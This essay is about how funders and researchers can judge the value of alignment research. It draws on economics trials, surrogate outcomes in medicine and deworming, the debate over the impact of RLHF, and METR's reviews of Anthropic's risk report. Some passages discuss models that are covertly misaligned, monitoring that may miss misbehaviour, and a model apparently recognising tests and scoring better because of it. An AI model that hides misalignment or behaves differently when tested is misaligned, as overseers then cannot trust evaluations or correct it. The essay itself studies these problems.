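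Another option is to test the judges. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and checking whether AI assistance helps people find them. Researchers could also train an AI only on text from before a certain date, then score its forecasts of what happened afterwards. These tests would show whether a way of judging works on mistakes that someone understood well enough to plant, or on events that have already happened, but judges might do worse with a mistake that nobody has noticed.

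The harm from neglecting conceptual research depends on how much of it alignment needs. Carlsmith reports that some people think it is the only kind of research that matters and others think it is irrelevant. Carlsmith expects it to be necessary for safely building AI much more capable than people, but is cautiously optimistic that mostly experimental work could produce AI systems as good at alignment research as the best humans. Those systems could then help with the conceptual work. If that is right, a shortage of conceptual research now would do less harm.

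Setting a research agenda or building up a field is hard to evaluate for a different reason. The benefits spread to groups that weren't funded. Suppose a funder awards grants by lottery to research groups that want to develop new agendas. Each group would have produced five useful papers if no grants had been made. The winners produce ten, and the losers, who read the winners' work and borrow their ideas, produce eight. Comparing winners with losers shows a gain of two papers per group, although the grants led to five extra papers from each winner and three from each loser. The comparison therefore understates the benefit, whereas the trial in the factory example overstated it because the treated regions took something from the others. A misguided agenda could spread in the same way, and the comparison would then understate the harm.

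### What happens when funders follow the measurements

Todd Moss, in *More evidence won't save development*, complains that trials have led economists to confuse what they can measure with what is important, and Ravallion has a similar worry about which aid projects researchers evaluate. Moss's example is a trial that connected very poor households in western Kenya to the electricity grid and found little benefit after two or three years. Moss thinks electricity matters more to businesses than to households, but no business would volunteer to have blackouts as part of a control group. The trial was informative about poor households, but Moss has heard people cite it as a reason not to bother with electricity connections at all.

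A reader of Moss's essay replied that small studies can still help explain growth if researchers choose them for that purpose. Researchers could ask which obstacles keep an economy poor and test ways to remove them, instead of looking for any effect they can measure cleanly.

Pritchett puts more of the blame on donors' need to justify themselves than on the trials. After the Cold War, Western governments had to give voters new reasons to support foreign aid, and in 2000 the United Nations adopted narrow goals meant to produce concrete results. The education goal was for every child to finish primary school, whatever the child learned. Donors then wanted to know which programmes met such goals, and they could find out from trials.

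Alignment funders have similar reasons to prefer evidence of a falling rate of bad behaviour to an argument about future systems. This preference may lead researchers to concentrate on failures that already have a test. Developers are likely to notice and fix many of those failures anyway, because they show up in products that people use. A failure could do more damage because nobody knows how to measure it, but a funder who requires measurable progress will tend not to pay for work on it.

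But funding work that nobody can check is also risky. Without an outside test, researchers judge one another's work by the field's own standards, which newcomers learn from whoever is already there. If most of the work is useless, those standards can drift away from usefulness while everyone sincerely believes the field is making progress.

More funding can make useful research harder to find. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals would lead to something useful, and that reviewers approve 80 percent of the useful ones and 20 percent of the others. They approve 26 proposals, of which eight, or 31 percent, are useful. Then a bigger budget attracts another 900 proposals, none of them useful. At the same approval rates, the reviewers now approve 206, of which only 4 percent are useful. The eight useful projects still get funded, but other researchers and future funders will have trouble finding them.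 If the reviewers had approved only 2 percent of the useless proposals, 29 percent of the approved projects would be useful, even with the extra applications.

A field's ability to correct itself depends more on whether researchers can check one another's work than on whether they measure their results. Psychologists measured their results carefully for decades, and many celebrated findings still failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Mathematicians rarely run experiments, but they can check one another's proofs. Conceptual alignment research cannot be checked by replication or by proof. Funders have good reason to support some of it, because some important problems may not be testable yet, but the case for expanding it quickly is weaker unless reviewers can reliably recognise good work.

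### Where the comparison with growth fails

Economists who study growth have many examples to examine. Pritchett calls the goal of national development "getting to Denmark", and economists can study Denmark itself. In an interview with the Mercatus Center, Pritchett pointed out that more and more poor countries, including China, India and Vietnam, have begun to grow quickly. Alignment researchers have no example of the success they want or the disaster they fear, because nobody has yet seen AI that is more capable than people in general, either aligned or misaligned.

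The probabilities in the estimate for the Indian institute were guesses, but Pritchett could base the gain on India's actual growth. An estimate for alignment research has to rely on argument even for the size of the benefit. Economists and governments can also learn from countries that took bad advice, such as Brazil, whose growth slowed for two decades at a cost that Pritchett puts at $7.5 trillion. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it.

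Even with all this evidence, economists can't agree on what causes growth. Good outcomes also don't show who deserves the credit. Pritchett notes in *A new paper about development and aid–and monkeys* that deaths before age five fell from 293 per 1,000 births in 1950 to about 33 in 2018. It may be impossible to know what foreign aid contributed, because nobody can observe the same years without it. If advanced AI turns out well, people will probably also argue about how much alignment research contributed.

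The comparison with economics also makes some alignment research look harder to judge than it is. Economists can't rerun India's history with different tariffs, but alignment researchers can retrain a model with one thing changed. Pritchett's complaint that trials miss the big questions therefore applies less to experimental alignment research, where a small study may be the first step towards understanding a larger system. It applies more to agendas and strategies, which researchers can't test this way.

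### Planning for a change that happens once

The spread of AI has no control group. Oliver Hanney, in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, argues that this leaves development economists with little to offer on some of the most urgent questions facing poor countries. A minister may want to know whether to borrow money for data centres or wait for cheaper models that can do most of what the government needs. A trial of an AI tool for teachers wouldn't answer that question, even if economists could publish it before the tool went out of date. The lenders, AI companies and consultants who do offer advice often have a stake in the answer.

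Hanney wants economists to keep running trials but also to do work that academic journals reward less, including building models of whole economies and thinking through several possible futures. Hanney also wants them to track what is already happening, such as how many people in poor countries use AI, what it costs them, and how well it works in their languages. They could get early warning of job losses by comparing the spread of AI among companies in rich countries with the amount of work those companies send to Pakistan and the Philippines. Hanney also proposes continuously updated reviews that combine new studies and compare different forecasts.

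Most controversially, Hanney wants economists to publish more informed speculation. They usually wait until they are 90 to 95 percent confident before submitting a paper, and he would like them to publish ideas at 70 to 80 percent. They would sometimes be embarrassingly wrong, but if they stay silent, governments will rely on technologists who, in his view, know little about economics or the countries concerned.

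If economists are well calibrated, about one in four of the claims they make with 75 percent confidence will be wrong. Readers can find out whether they are only if the claims are specific and someone goes back to check them. Otherwise speculation has the same weakness as any other conceptual research. Alignment researchers could make forecasts of this kind about the next generation of models, such as how often a model will behave differently when it recognises a test. A good record would give some reason to trust their forecasts about later systems, but less reason the more those systems differed from the ones they had forecast correctly.

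## What would have happened anyway, and whether the effect was good

Unlike a forecast, a claim about what others would have done without a piece of research can't be checked later. The longest dispute of this kind in alignment is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the field's best-known method. The two sides disagree about how much difference the early research made and whether that difference was good.

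### The value of an early result

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends several years of work on this method, which he expected others to develop sooner or later. A critic objected that the work must then have made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect that anything has in most of science and engineering. A simple model shows how much that might be worth:

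value = hazard per year × share of hazard removed × years sooner − harm from side effects

Suppose dangerous AI systems are in use and carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. A researcher finds a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk, one year before anyone else would have found it. The risk that year is 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, so the work is worth a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Developers may rely on the safeguard for decades, but after the first year they would have had it anyway.

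Suppose the same work also makes AI more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up progress. If that adds 0.2 points of risk, the net benefit is −0.1 points, and the world would have been safer without the researcher's contribution. Even a small acceleration might add that much. If another year of preparation would lower the eventual risk by 5 points, each week lost adds about 0.1 points, so losing two weeks would be enough.

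The model assumes that the hazard is the same every year. But if nobody has yet built a dangerous system, an early safeguard can help only through the later research it makes possible.

### Christiano's defence and Habryka's objections

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the method that OpenAI used shortly before it released ChatGPT. The researchers started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word in internet text, which often failed to do what its user wanted. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict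 which answers people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that scored higher. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

Christiano worked on earlier versions at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He expected the method to run into trouble once AI systems did things that people couldn't easily evaluate, and wanted researchers to build the simple version so they could study and fix its failures. Few people would work on the flaws of a method that nobody had tried. Some of the proposed fixes, such as debate between AI systems, need the same machinery for learning from human judgments.

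He thought the harm was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also doubted that delay was worth much, because if developers held back, people would underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang.

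Christiano published this in January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to speed up AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of that to human feedback. He also doubted that others would have developed the method soon. He knew of only one other company that had built its own system for it, Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

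Christiano answered that the model underneath ChatGPT was much better than the original GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. They would have noticed by GPT-4's release at the latest.

The two then found that they disagreed less about the money than they had thought. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for the year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised this by 2 to 5 percent. They still disagreed about how much sooner highly capable AI would arrive because of the release. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building such systems than most AI spending does, and that competition between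 Google and Microsoft would make things worse.

The speed-up model's invented figures show why the number of weeks matters. If the early work on human feedback was worth 0.1 points and each lost week subtracts 0.1 points, Christiano's estimate of a few days leaves a small net benefit. Half of Habryka's estimate is four to eight weeks, which would subtract 0.4 to 0.8 points and make the work clearly harmful. The estimates cover slightly different things, since Christiano's is for his own contribution and Habryka's is for the method's part in ChatGPT. Christiano also thinks it may have been good for people to notice AI's progress earlier.

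The objection Christiano found most compelling was that researchers couldn't make much use of their head start. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. Researchers might have done better to work on something else until those models arrived.

### What the InstructGPT figures show

The dispute returned in 2026 as part of a broader accusation. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that people who joined AI companies to make AI safe did much to start the race between those companies. He includes himself in some of the criticism. He disputes Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations.

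Against this, Ngo quotes OpenAI's announcement that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He adds that this GPT-3 had also had supervised fine-tuning. If so, adding human feedback to supervised fine-tuning would have improved the answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

But Ouyang and colleagues made that claim about GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They write that InstructGPT and GPT-3 had the same architecture and differed only in that InstructGPT had been fine-tuned on human data. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of imitation and feedback. Ngo cites a chart in the paper that compares all the other models with the supervised model, which may explain the confusion.

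In a more relevant comparison from the paper, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the supervised baseline about 73 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. So feedback added something to imitation, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were, because people might choose a slightly better answer almost every time.

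Beth Barnes of METR suggested another reason for caution, which was that the model had learned to please the same contractors who then judged it. Ngo conceded that allowing for this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". Ouyang and colleagues had checked for this by asking contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. That is reassuring about fine-tuning as a whole, but again it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of imitation.

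Habryka and Ngo also point to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which became known for bizarre and hostile replies. It apparently hadn't been trained with human feedback, but outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it. One commenter noted that it repeated itself in ways that other models without such training did not. Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. The example still shows that an average preference rate can miss what matters to a company, which may worry more about its chatbot's worst answers than its typical ones.

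Researchers could still settle the technical part of this argument. They could train two copies of an old model with the same budget, one only on good conversations and the other with human feedback as well, and compare their usual and worst answers. If the first copy did nearly as well, Christiano would be right about the technique. But the experiment could not show how the public, Google and Microsoft would have reacted if that copy had been released in November 2022.

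### When the "someone else" is a colleague

Much of Ngo's case is about events that people can check. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. John Schulman presented WebGPT, a web-browsing model, as alignment work because looking things up would make a model more honest, and ChatGPT later reused much of its code. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, whose first paper proposed building a general assistant so that researchers could practise aligning it.

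Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main complaint is that these researchers meant to advance alignment faster than AI's abilities, did much to advance those abilities, and kept finding reasons why this was fine. One common reason was that someone else would have done it anyway. Ngo points out that the people most likely to do it were alignment researchers at the other companies, who were using the same excuse.

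Ngo also disputes the argument about overhangs. One version holds that if AI progress had started later, developers would already have had a large stock of computer chips, and progress would have been dangerously fast. But successful AI products have drawn enormous sums into making chips. A commenter replied that an early start still means fewer chips at any given level of AI ability. The most dangerous period would then last longer, giving people more time to study systems that are close to dangerous. Both effects are plausible, and comparing them would require knowing how investment would have grown without ChatGPT.

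Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI, agreed that alignment research had sped up AI but wanted Ngo to count the benefits too. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't try to, and they often write out their reasoning in words people can monitor. Marks thinks alignment work may deserve some credit for this. Ngo replied that people had mostly been lucky. No experiment can show whether companies would have built something more dangerous if alignment researchers had stayed away.

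People who hold back an idea are even harder to credit. Jan Kulveit described how his research group in Prague saw in early 2023 that language models would be more capable if they had space to write out their thoughts, as people do on paper. The group didn't publish the idea and worked on other things. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A funder who looks only at what applicants have produced will miss any harm they chose to avoid.

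Because such claims are easy to distort, Ngo wants people to treat appeals to alternative histories that are hard to evaluate as rationalization by default, unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity. A commenter objected that this would rule out too many good plans. Ngo also wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. This proposal is easier to accept. Christiano's belief that debate would soon work on small models is a good example, because it was specific enough to be shown wrong.

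### Marginal and shared credit

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion estimate because crediting billions each to ChatGPT, GPT-3, the invention of GPT-3's architecture and every important decision at Google would give a total far larger than all the variation in AI investment. He later conceded that the effects of independent causes don't add up so simply. If annual investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each typically shift it by $10 billion, because variances add and 100 × 10² = 100².

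A commenter gave a different reason why the claims might exceed the total. Suppose two people start a successful company, and neither would have done it without the other. Each founder's marginal credit, the value that would be lost without that person, is then the company's whole value. Both claims are true, but it is a mistake to add them, because the sum is twice what the company is worth.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total so that the shares do add up. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and credit each with the value added on joining. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining. With two contributors, A and B, there are only two orders:

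A's share = ½ × value of A alone + ½ × (value of both − value of B alone)

The table applies this to three invented cases, each with a total value of 100.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Marginal credit, A and B | Sum | Shapley value, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders who need each other | 0 | 0 | 100 and 100 | 200 | 50 and 50 |
| Two laboratories that would each find the same method | 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 50 and 50 |
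| A researcher and an engineer who achieve more together | 40 | 10 | 90 and 60 | 150 | 65 and 35 |

The laboratories' marginal credits add up to zero, even though the method is worth 100. The same thing can happen with harm. If any one of three companies would have been enough to start a race, the staff of each can truthfully say that their company made no difference. The Shapley value instead gives each company a third of the blame.

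A funder deciding on a single grant needs the marginal figure, because it measures what the grant would change. Adding marginal figures together can count the same work more than once, since a training programme, its donor and the laboratory that hires its graduate may each claim all of the graduate's work. Shapley values avoid this double counting but require even more guesses about alternative histories. The formula above, for example, requires estimates of what A and B would each have achieved alone.

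Marginal credit can also mislead people whose decisions are linked. If alignment researchers at three companies all reason the same way, none of them should treat the other two companies' plans as fixed. Ngo recommends that people act as if they were choosing for a wider group than themselves. This advice doesn't settle whether the group should have stayed out of AI companies. One of Ngo's critics argued that if everyone who worried about safety left, AI would be in the hands of people who worried less.

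### Why the risk from current models is low

Evaluators have a similar problem assigning credit when several things protect against the same danger. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all situations. It also argued that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the other kinds of misalignment it considered, but were only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model was secretly misaligned in all situations.

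METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

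This is an informed judgment, not a measurement. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also veto it, although the company removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

The finding could also be misread as evidence that alignment training is worth little. Suppose that a catastrophe needs a model that is capable of causing one, that tries to, and that gets past the safeguards:

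risk = chance it is capable × chance it tries × chance safeguards fail

Suppose these chances are 1 percent, 10 percent and 50 percent, and that the model would be twice as likely to try without alignment training. The risk is then 0.05 percent with the training and 0.1 percent without it, so the training's marginal credit is 0.05 percentage points. If the chance that the model is capable were 50 percent instead of 1 percent, the risk would be 2.5 percent, so the credit for limited capability is about 2.45 points, nearly 50 times the credit for training. But once that chance reaches 50 percent, the same training lowers the risk from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and its credit rises to 2.5 points.

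That change may not be far off. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, the protection from limited capability may not last long. Anthropic also warns in its report that dangerous abilities might increase suddenly as models grow, and that its current models might have stronger covert abilities than its tests suggest.

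## Early results used in place of the final outcome

Developers have to decide what to release before they can find out whether today's alignment training will hold in a far more capable model. Doctors and economists face similar delays. A cancer trial may take ten years to show whether a drug prolongs life, and children in an experimental classroom won't have careers for another two decades. Researchers therefore use a surrogate outcome, which is something that changes sooner, such as tumour size or a test score, in place of the result they care about.

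A surrogate needs to do more than predict the final outcome. People with grey hair are more likely to die within ten years than people without it, but hair dye doesn't prolong anyone's life. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once researchers know someone's surrogate result, knowing whether that person had the treatment must not help them predict the final outcome. For this to hold, the treatment must affect the final outcome only through the surrogate:

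total effect = effect through the surrogate + effect by other routes

A surrogate is reliable only if the intervention has almost no effect on the final outcome except through the surrogate. Tutoring that raises test scores may also make children more confident, which could help them at work, and the scores would not measure that benefit. If the tutoring instead put children off studying, their scores could rise while their adult earnings fell. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

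A surrogate can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both it and the final outcome. Children with ambitious parents may get both higher scores and better jobs, so scores predict earnings partly because of the parents. A programme that raised scores without changing the parents would then raise earnings by less than we would predict from the scores. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, a surrogate can fail in this way even if the treatment affects the final outcome only through the surrogate.

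### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

One early measure rarely captures everything a programme does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the final outcome. They need two sets of data. The new study records who got the treatment and how they did early on, but not how they ended up. The older data contain early results and final outcomes, and needn't show who had any treatment. Researchers use the older data to work out how early results predict the final outcome, apply that relation to everyone in the new study, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups. In the simplest version, with two early results, this comes to:

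predicted long-term effect = (effect on result A × weight of A) + (effect on result B × weight of B)

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with $100 more a year in adult earnings, and each extra point in reading with $50 more, so the predicted gain in earnings is $500 a year.

This prediction is right on average under three assumptions. The new study must compare the groups fairly, as a randomized trial does. The early results must together satisfy Prentice's condition, which is more plausible when there are several, because each can capture an effect of the treatment that the others miss. They must also predict the final outcome in the new study just as they did in the older data, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers can't check either of the last two assumptions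 with these data alone, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where they already knew the answer. In the late 1980s, California ran a randomized trial of a programme that helped people on welfare find work. They had employment records for the following nine years from four places. They set aside the long-term results for one, Riverside, where 4,405 people had been eligible for the programme and 1,040 had not. They tried to predict those results from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The Riverside programme had actually raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

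| Early results used | Estimate if the average effect so far simply lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 quarters | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme got people into work quickly, but the advantage faded. Anyone who assumed after six quarters that it would last would have estimated nearly twice the true effect, while the index's estimate was almost exactly right. An official with a sound index could have had an accurate estimate seven years early.

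The test makes the method look a little better than it is. After two quarters the index gave about half the true effect, and the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only by checking the nine-year result. Their data also failed the check for comparability. Riverside residents worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same background and early record. If that gap is the same for everyone, it cancels out when researchers compare the treated with the untreated, and this may be roughly what happened here. But the six-quarter data allow any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points if comparability is not assumed, and from −18.6 to 12.4 if Prentice's condition is not assumed.

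Athey and colleagues therefore want economists to build a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the surrogate approach on nine long-running trials in development economics. The predictions tended to be too low, though they were more precise than estimates from the actual long-term outcomes. One would expect underestimates if early measures miss some of the ways programmes help. A funder could tolerate that kind of error, but a surrogate can also get the direction of an effect wrong.

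### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes why doctors treated these extra beats with drugs. The beats make the heart pump less blood and can turn into a fatal rhythm, so it seemed that suppressing them should save lives.

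The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore succeeded on the surrogate measure before the comparison began. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

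If the drugs had made no difference, about 26 of the 755 would have died, so there were about 37 additional deaths. Suppressing the extra beats may still have saved some people, in which case the drugs' other effects killed more than 37. The researchers couldn't explain why the drugs were so dangerous.

The doctors' clear and plausible account of how the treatment would work wasn't enough. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an analysis by the philosopher Holman, who also blames the drug industry and sees the episode as a case of massive bias by sponsors. AI companies have a similar interest in the measures used to judge their models.

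Doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the CAST result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes them for extending it to people with quite different heart conditions, although everyone in the trial had recently had a heart attack and had frequent extra beats. A surrogate that fails for one treatment and one group of patients may still work for others.

### Waiting twenty years in Kenya

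Researchers do occasionally wait for the final outcome. In 1998 a charity began a deworming programme for 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where over 90 percent of pupils had worms. It couldn't treat every school at once, so the researchers listed the schools by area and size and assigned every third school on the list to the same group. The first group started treatment in 1998, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001. Pupils in the first two groups were due to get an average of 2.4 more years of treatment than pupils in the third.

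Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, followed a sample of about 7,500 of these pupils into adulthood. They traced people who had moved within Kenya and abroad, and after 20 years had an effective survey rate of 84 percent among those still alive. People from the early schools lived in households that consumed 14 percent more per person, and they earned 6.5 percent more themselves. If deworming did nothing, chance would produce a consumption gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time and an earnings gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time. But the pills cost less than a dollar per child per year, so even a small true effect would be worth having.

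The effects behind these averages differed unexpectedly by age and sex. Consumption rose by 46 percent among people who had been over 12 when the programme began, but the estimate for younger pupils was slightly negative. The researchers had predicted little difference by age. Women had gained more than men in schooling, test scores and self-reported health, yet the estimated economic gains were larger for men. Hamory and colleagues suggest that Kenyan women had fewer opportunities to turn education into income. Anyone using schooling as the surrogate would have expected larger economic gains for women.

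Researchers had already been arguing about deworming for years in what they called the worm wars. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* recounts that a 2015 reanalysis found errors and missing data in the original Kenyan study, and that supporters of deworming then attacked the reanalysis. GiveWell read the new results as good evidence for a smaller effect on school attendance than the original study had found.

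Reviews also disagreed about health. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, found no average benefit from treating whole populations, while a rival review found that treated children gained weight. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that the two estimates were by then almost equal. Cochrane estimated a gain of 0.11 kilograms and the rival review 0.13 kilograms, but the margin of error just included zero in Cochrane's estimate and excluded it in the other.

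It is hard to see how such a small change in weight could make adults 14 percent better off. Deworming may have worked in a way that the health measures missed, or the long-term result may be partly luck. GiveWell mostly suspects luck. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (2023), its researcher Alex Cohen explains that early evidence about health and other ways deworming might raise income had suggested a gain of about 1 percent. Two decades of follow-up surveys suggested about 11 percent. GiveWell settled on 1.4 percent, which is only about 4 percent of the way from the first figure to the second.

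The measured effect had also shrunk from one survey to the next. Cohen was unsure whether the decline was real, since the surveys measured income in different ways, and cut the estimated value of deworming by 10 percent to allow for it. GiveWell's main worry was whether the result would hold elsewhere, partly because El Niño had caused unusual weather around the time of the study. It still thought deworming was worth funding and recommended another $1.4 million for it in May 2025.

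### Scores, citations and adoption

People who judge alignment research also use surrogates, most often safety test scores, citations, and adoption by AI companies or governments. None of the three easily meets Prentice's condition.

A test score can show how an alignment method changes a model's behaviour, but not the method's other effects on the world. Training with human feedback improved GPT-3's answers and, if Oliver Habryka is right, also drew billions of dollars into building more powerful AI. A score for the quality of the answers would show only the improvement. CAST exposed the same weakness, since doctors could not tell from the extra heartbeats what else the drugs were doing.

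Citations are further from the final outcome, because a paper can't make an AI system safer until somebody uses it. A laboratory's fame may both attract citations and help get its methods into products, so citations could predict influence without causing it. A grant that paid for better publicity would then raise citations and do little else. Researchers also cite papers when criticizing them, or in work that makes AI more capable. Citation counts also leave out decisions not to publish, such as the Prague research group's decision to keep a dangerous idea to itself.

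Adoption is the most persuasive of these surrogates, since most safety methods can't protect anyone until a developer uses them. But companies adopt methods for their own reasons, including profit. Human feedback is among the most widely adopted products of alignment research, and people still disagree about whether it made the world safer. Adoption can also be shallow, as when Kenya's education ministry adopted contract teachers without getting the gains the charity had. A funder may be able to forecast accurately whether a government will adopt a safety rule, but that doesn't show the rule will work.

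The surrogate index doesn't work for these measures because it needs older data that include the final outcome. Athey and colleagues could predict long-term outcomes in Riverside because they had records of thousands of people in other places over the same nine years. Nobody has records that link the early test scores of AI systems far more capable than people to what those systems eventually did. The weights in the formula therefore have to come from judgment, so two people who agree about every score can still disagree completely about the benefit.

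Developers could estimate weights for a nearer outcome. They could record each model's scores before release, then count how often it deceived users or exceeded its permissions during the following year. After enough releases, they would know which tests had predicted this behavior. The record would cover a few dozen related models at best, and only the kinds of harm that had already happened, but it would begin the library that Athey and colleagues want.

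### Safety scores that tracked general ability

General ability is the most important common cause for safety tests. A more capable model may score better on a test of ethics simply because it understands the questions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

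| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

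For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of about 0.82. A developer who trained a larger model could therefore report better results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not the developer means to mislead anyone. More capable models did worse on the tests with negative correlations, so building a bigger model wouldn't by itself improve those scores.

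A test whose scores correlate highly with general ability can still be useful, since understanding ethics may help a model behave well. But general ability also makes a model more dangerous if it misbehaves, so the score and the risk can rise together, as in the surrogate paradox. A low correlation isn't enough to make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

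Ren and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to comparisons between different models. Across language models, the Brier score, which measures how well a model judges its own confidence, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The researchers accept that the score can still be useful for comparing two techniques on the same model. Experiments on two copies of a model avoid much of the problem because both copies start with the same abilities.

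The 2024 correlations were measured on models that are now very old, and they may have changed since. Developers can train directly against a failure, and Anthropic's AI agents reduced flattery this way in 2026. Capable models may also score well because they recognise the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to do in peralice's small experiment. If newer models generally do this, safety scores may exaggerate progress even on tests where they correlated only weakly with capability in 2024.

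### What rewards do to a measure

Once money or reputation depends on a score, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with what the score was supposed to measure. Economists call the resulting loss of meaning Goodhart's law. Schools that "teach to the test" are the usual example. Athey and colleagues give another from advertising. If a company's past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in buying. A new advertisement that tricks people into clicking would get a high score based on the old data, even though it would sell nothing.

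A simple model shows how much the meaning of a score can change. Suppose that a model's safety score is the sum of its real safety and some skill that helps only on the test, and that these are independent. If one model scores higher than average, the share of its lead that we should expect to be real is:

real share = variance of real safety / (variance of real safety + variance of test skill)

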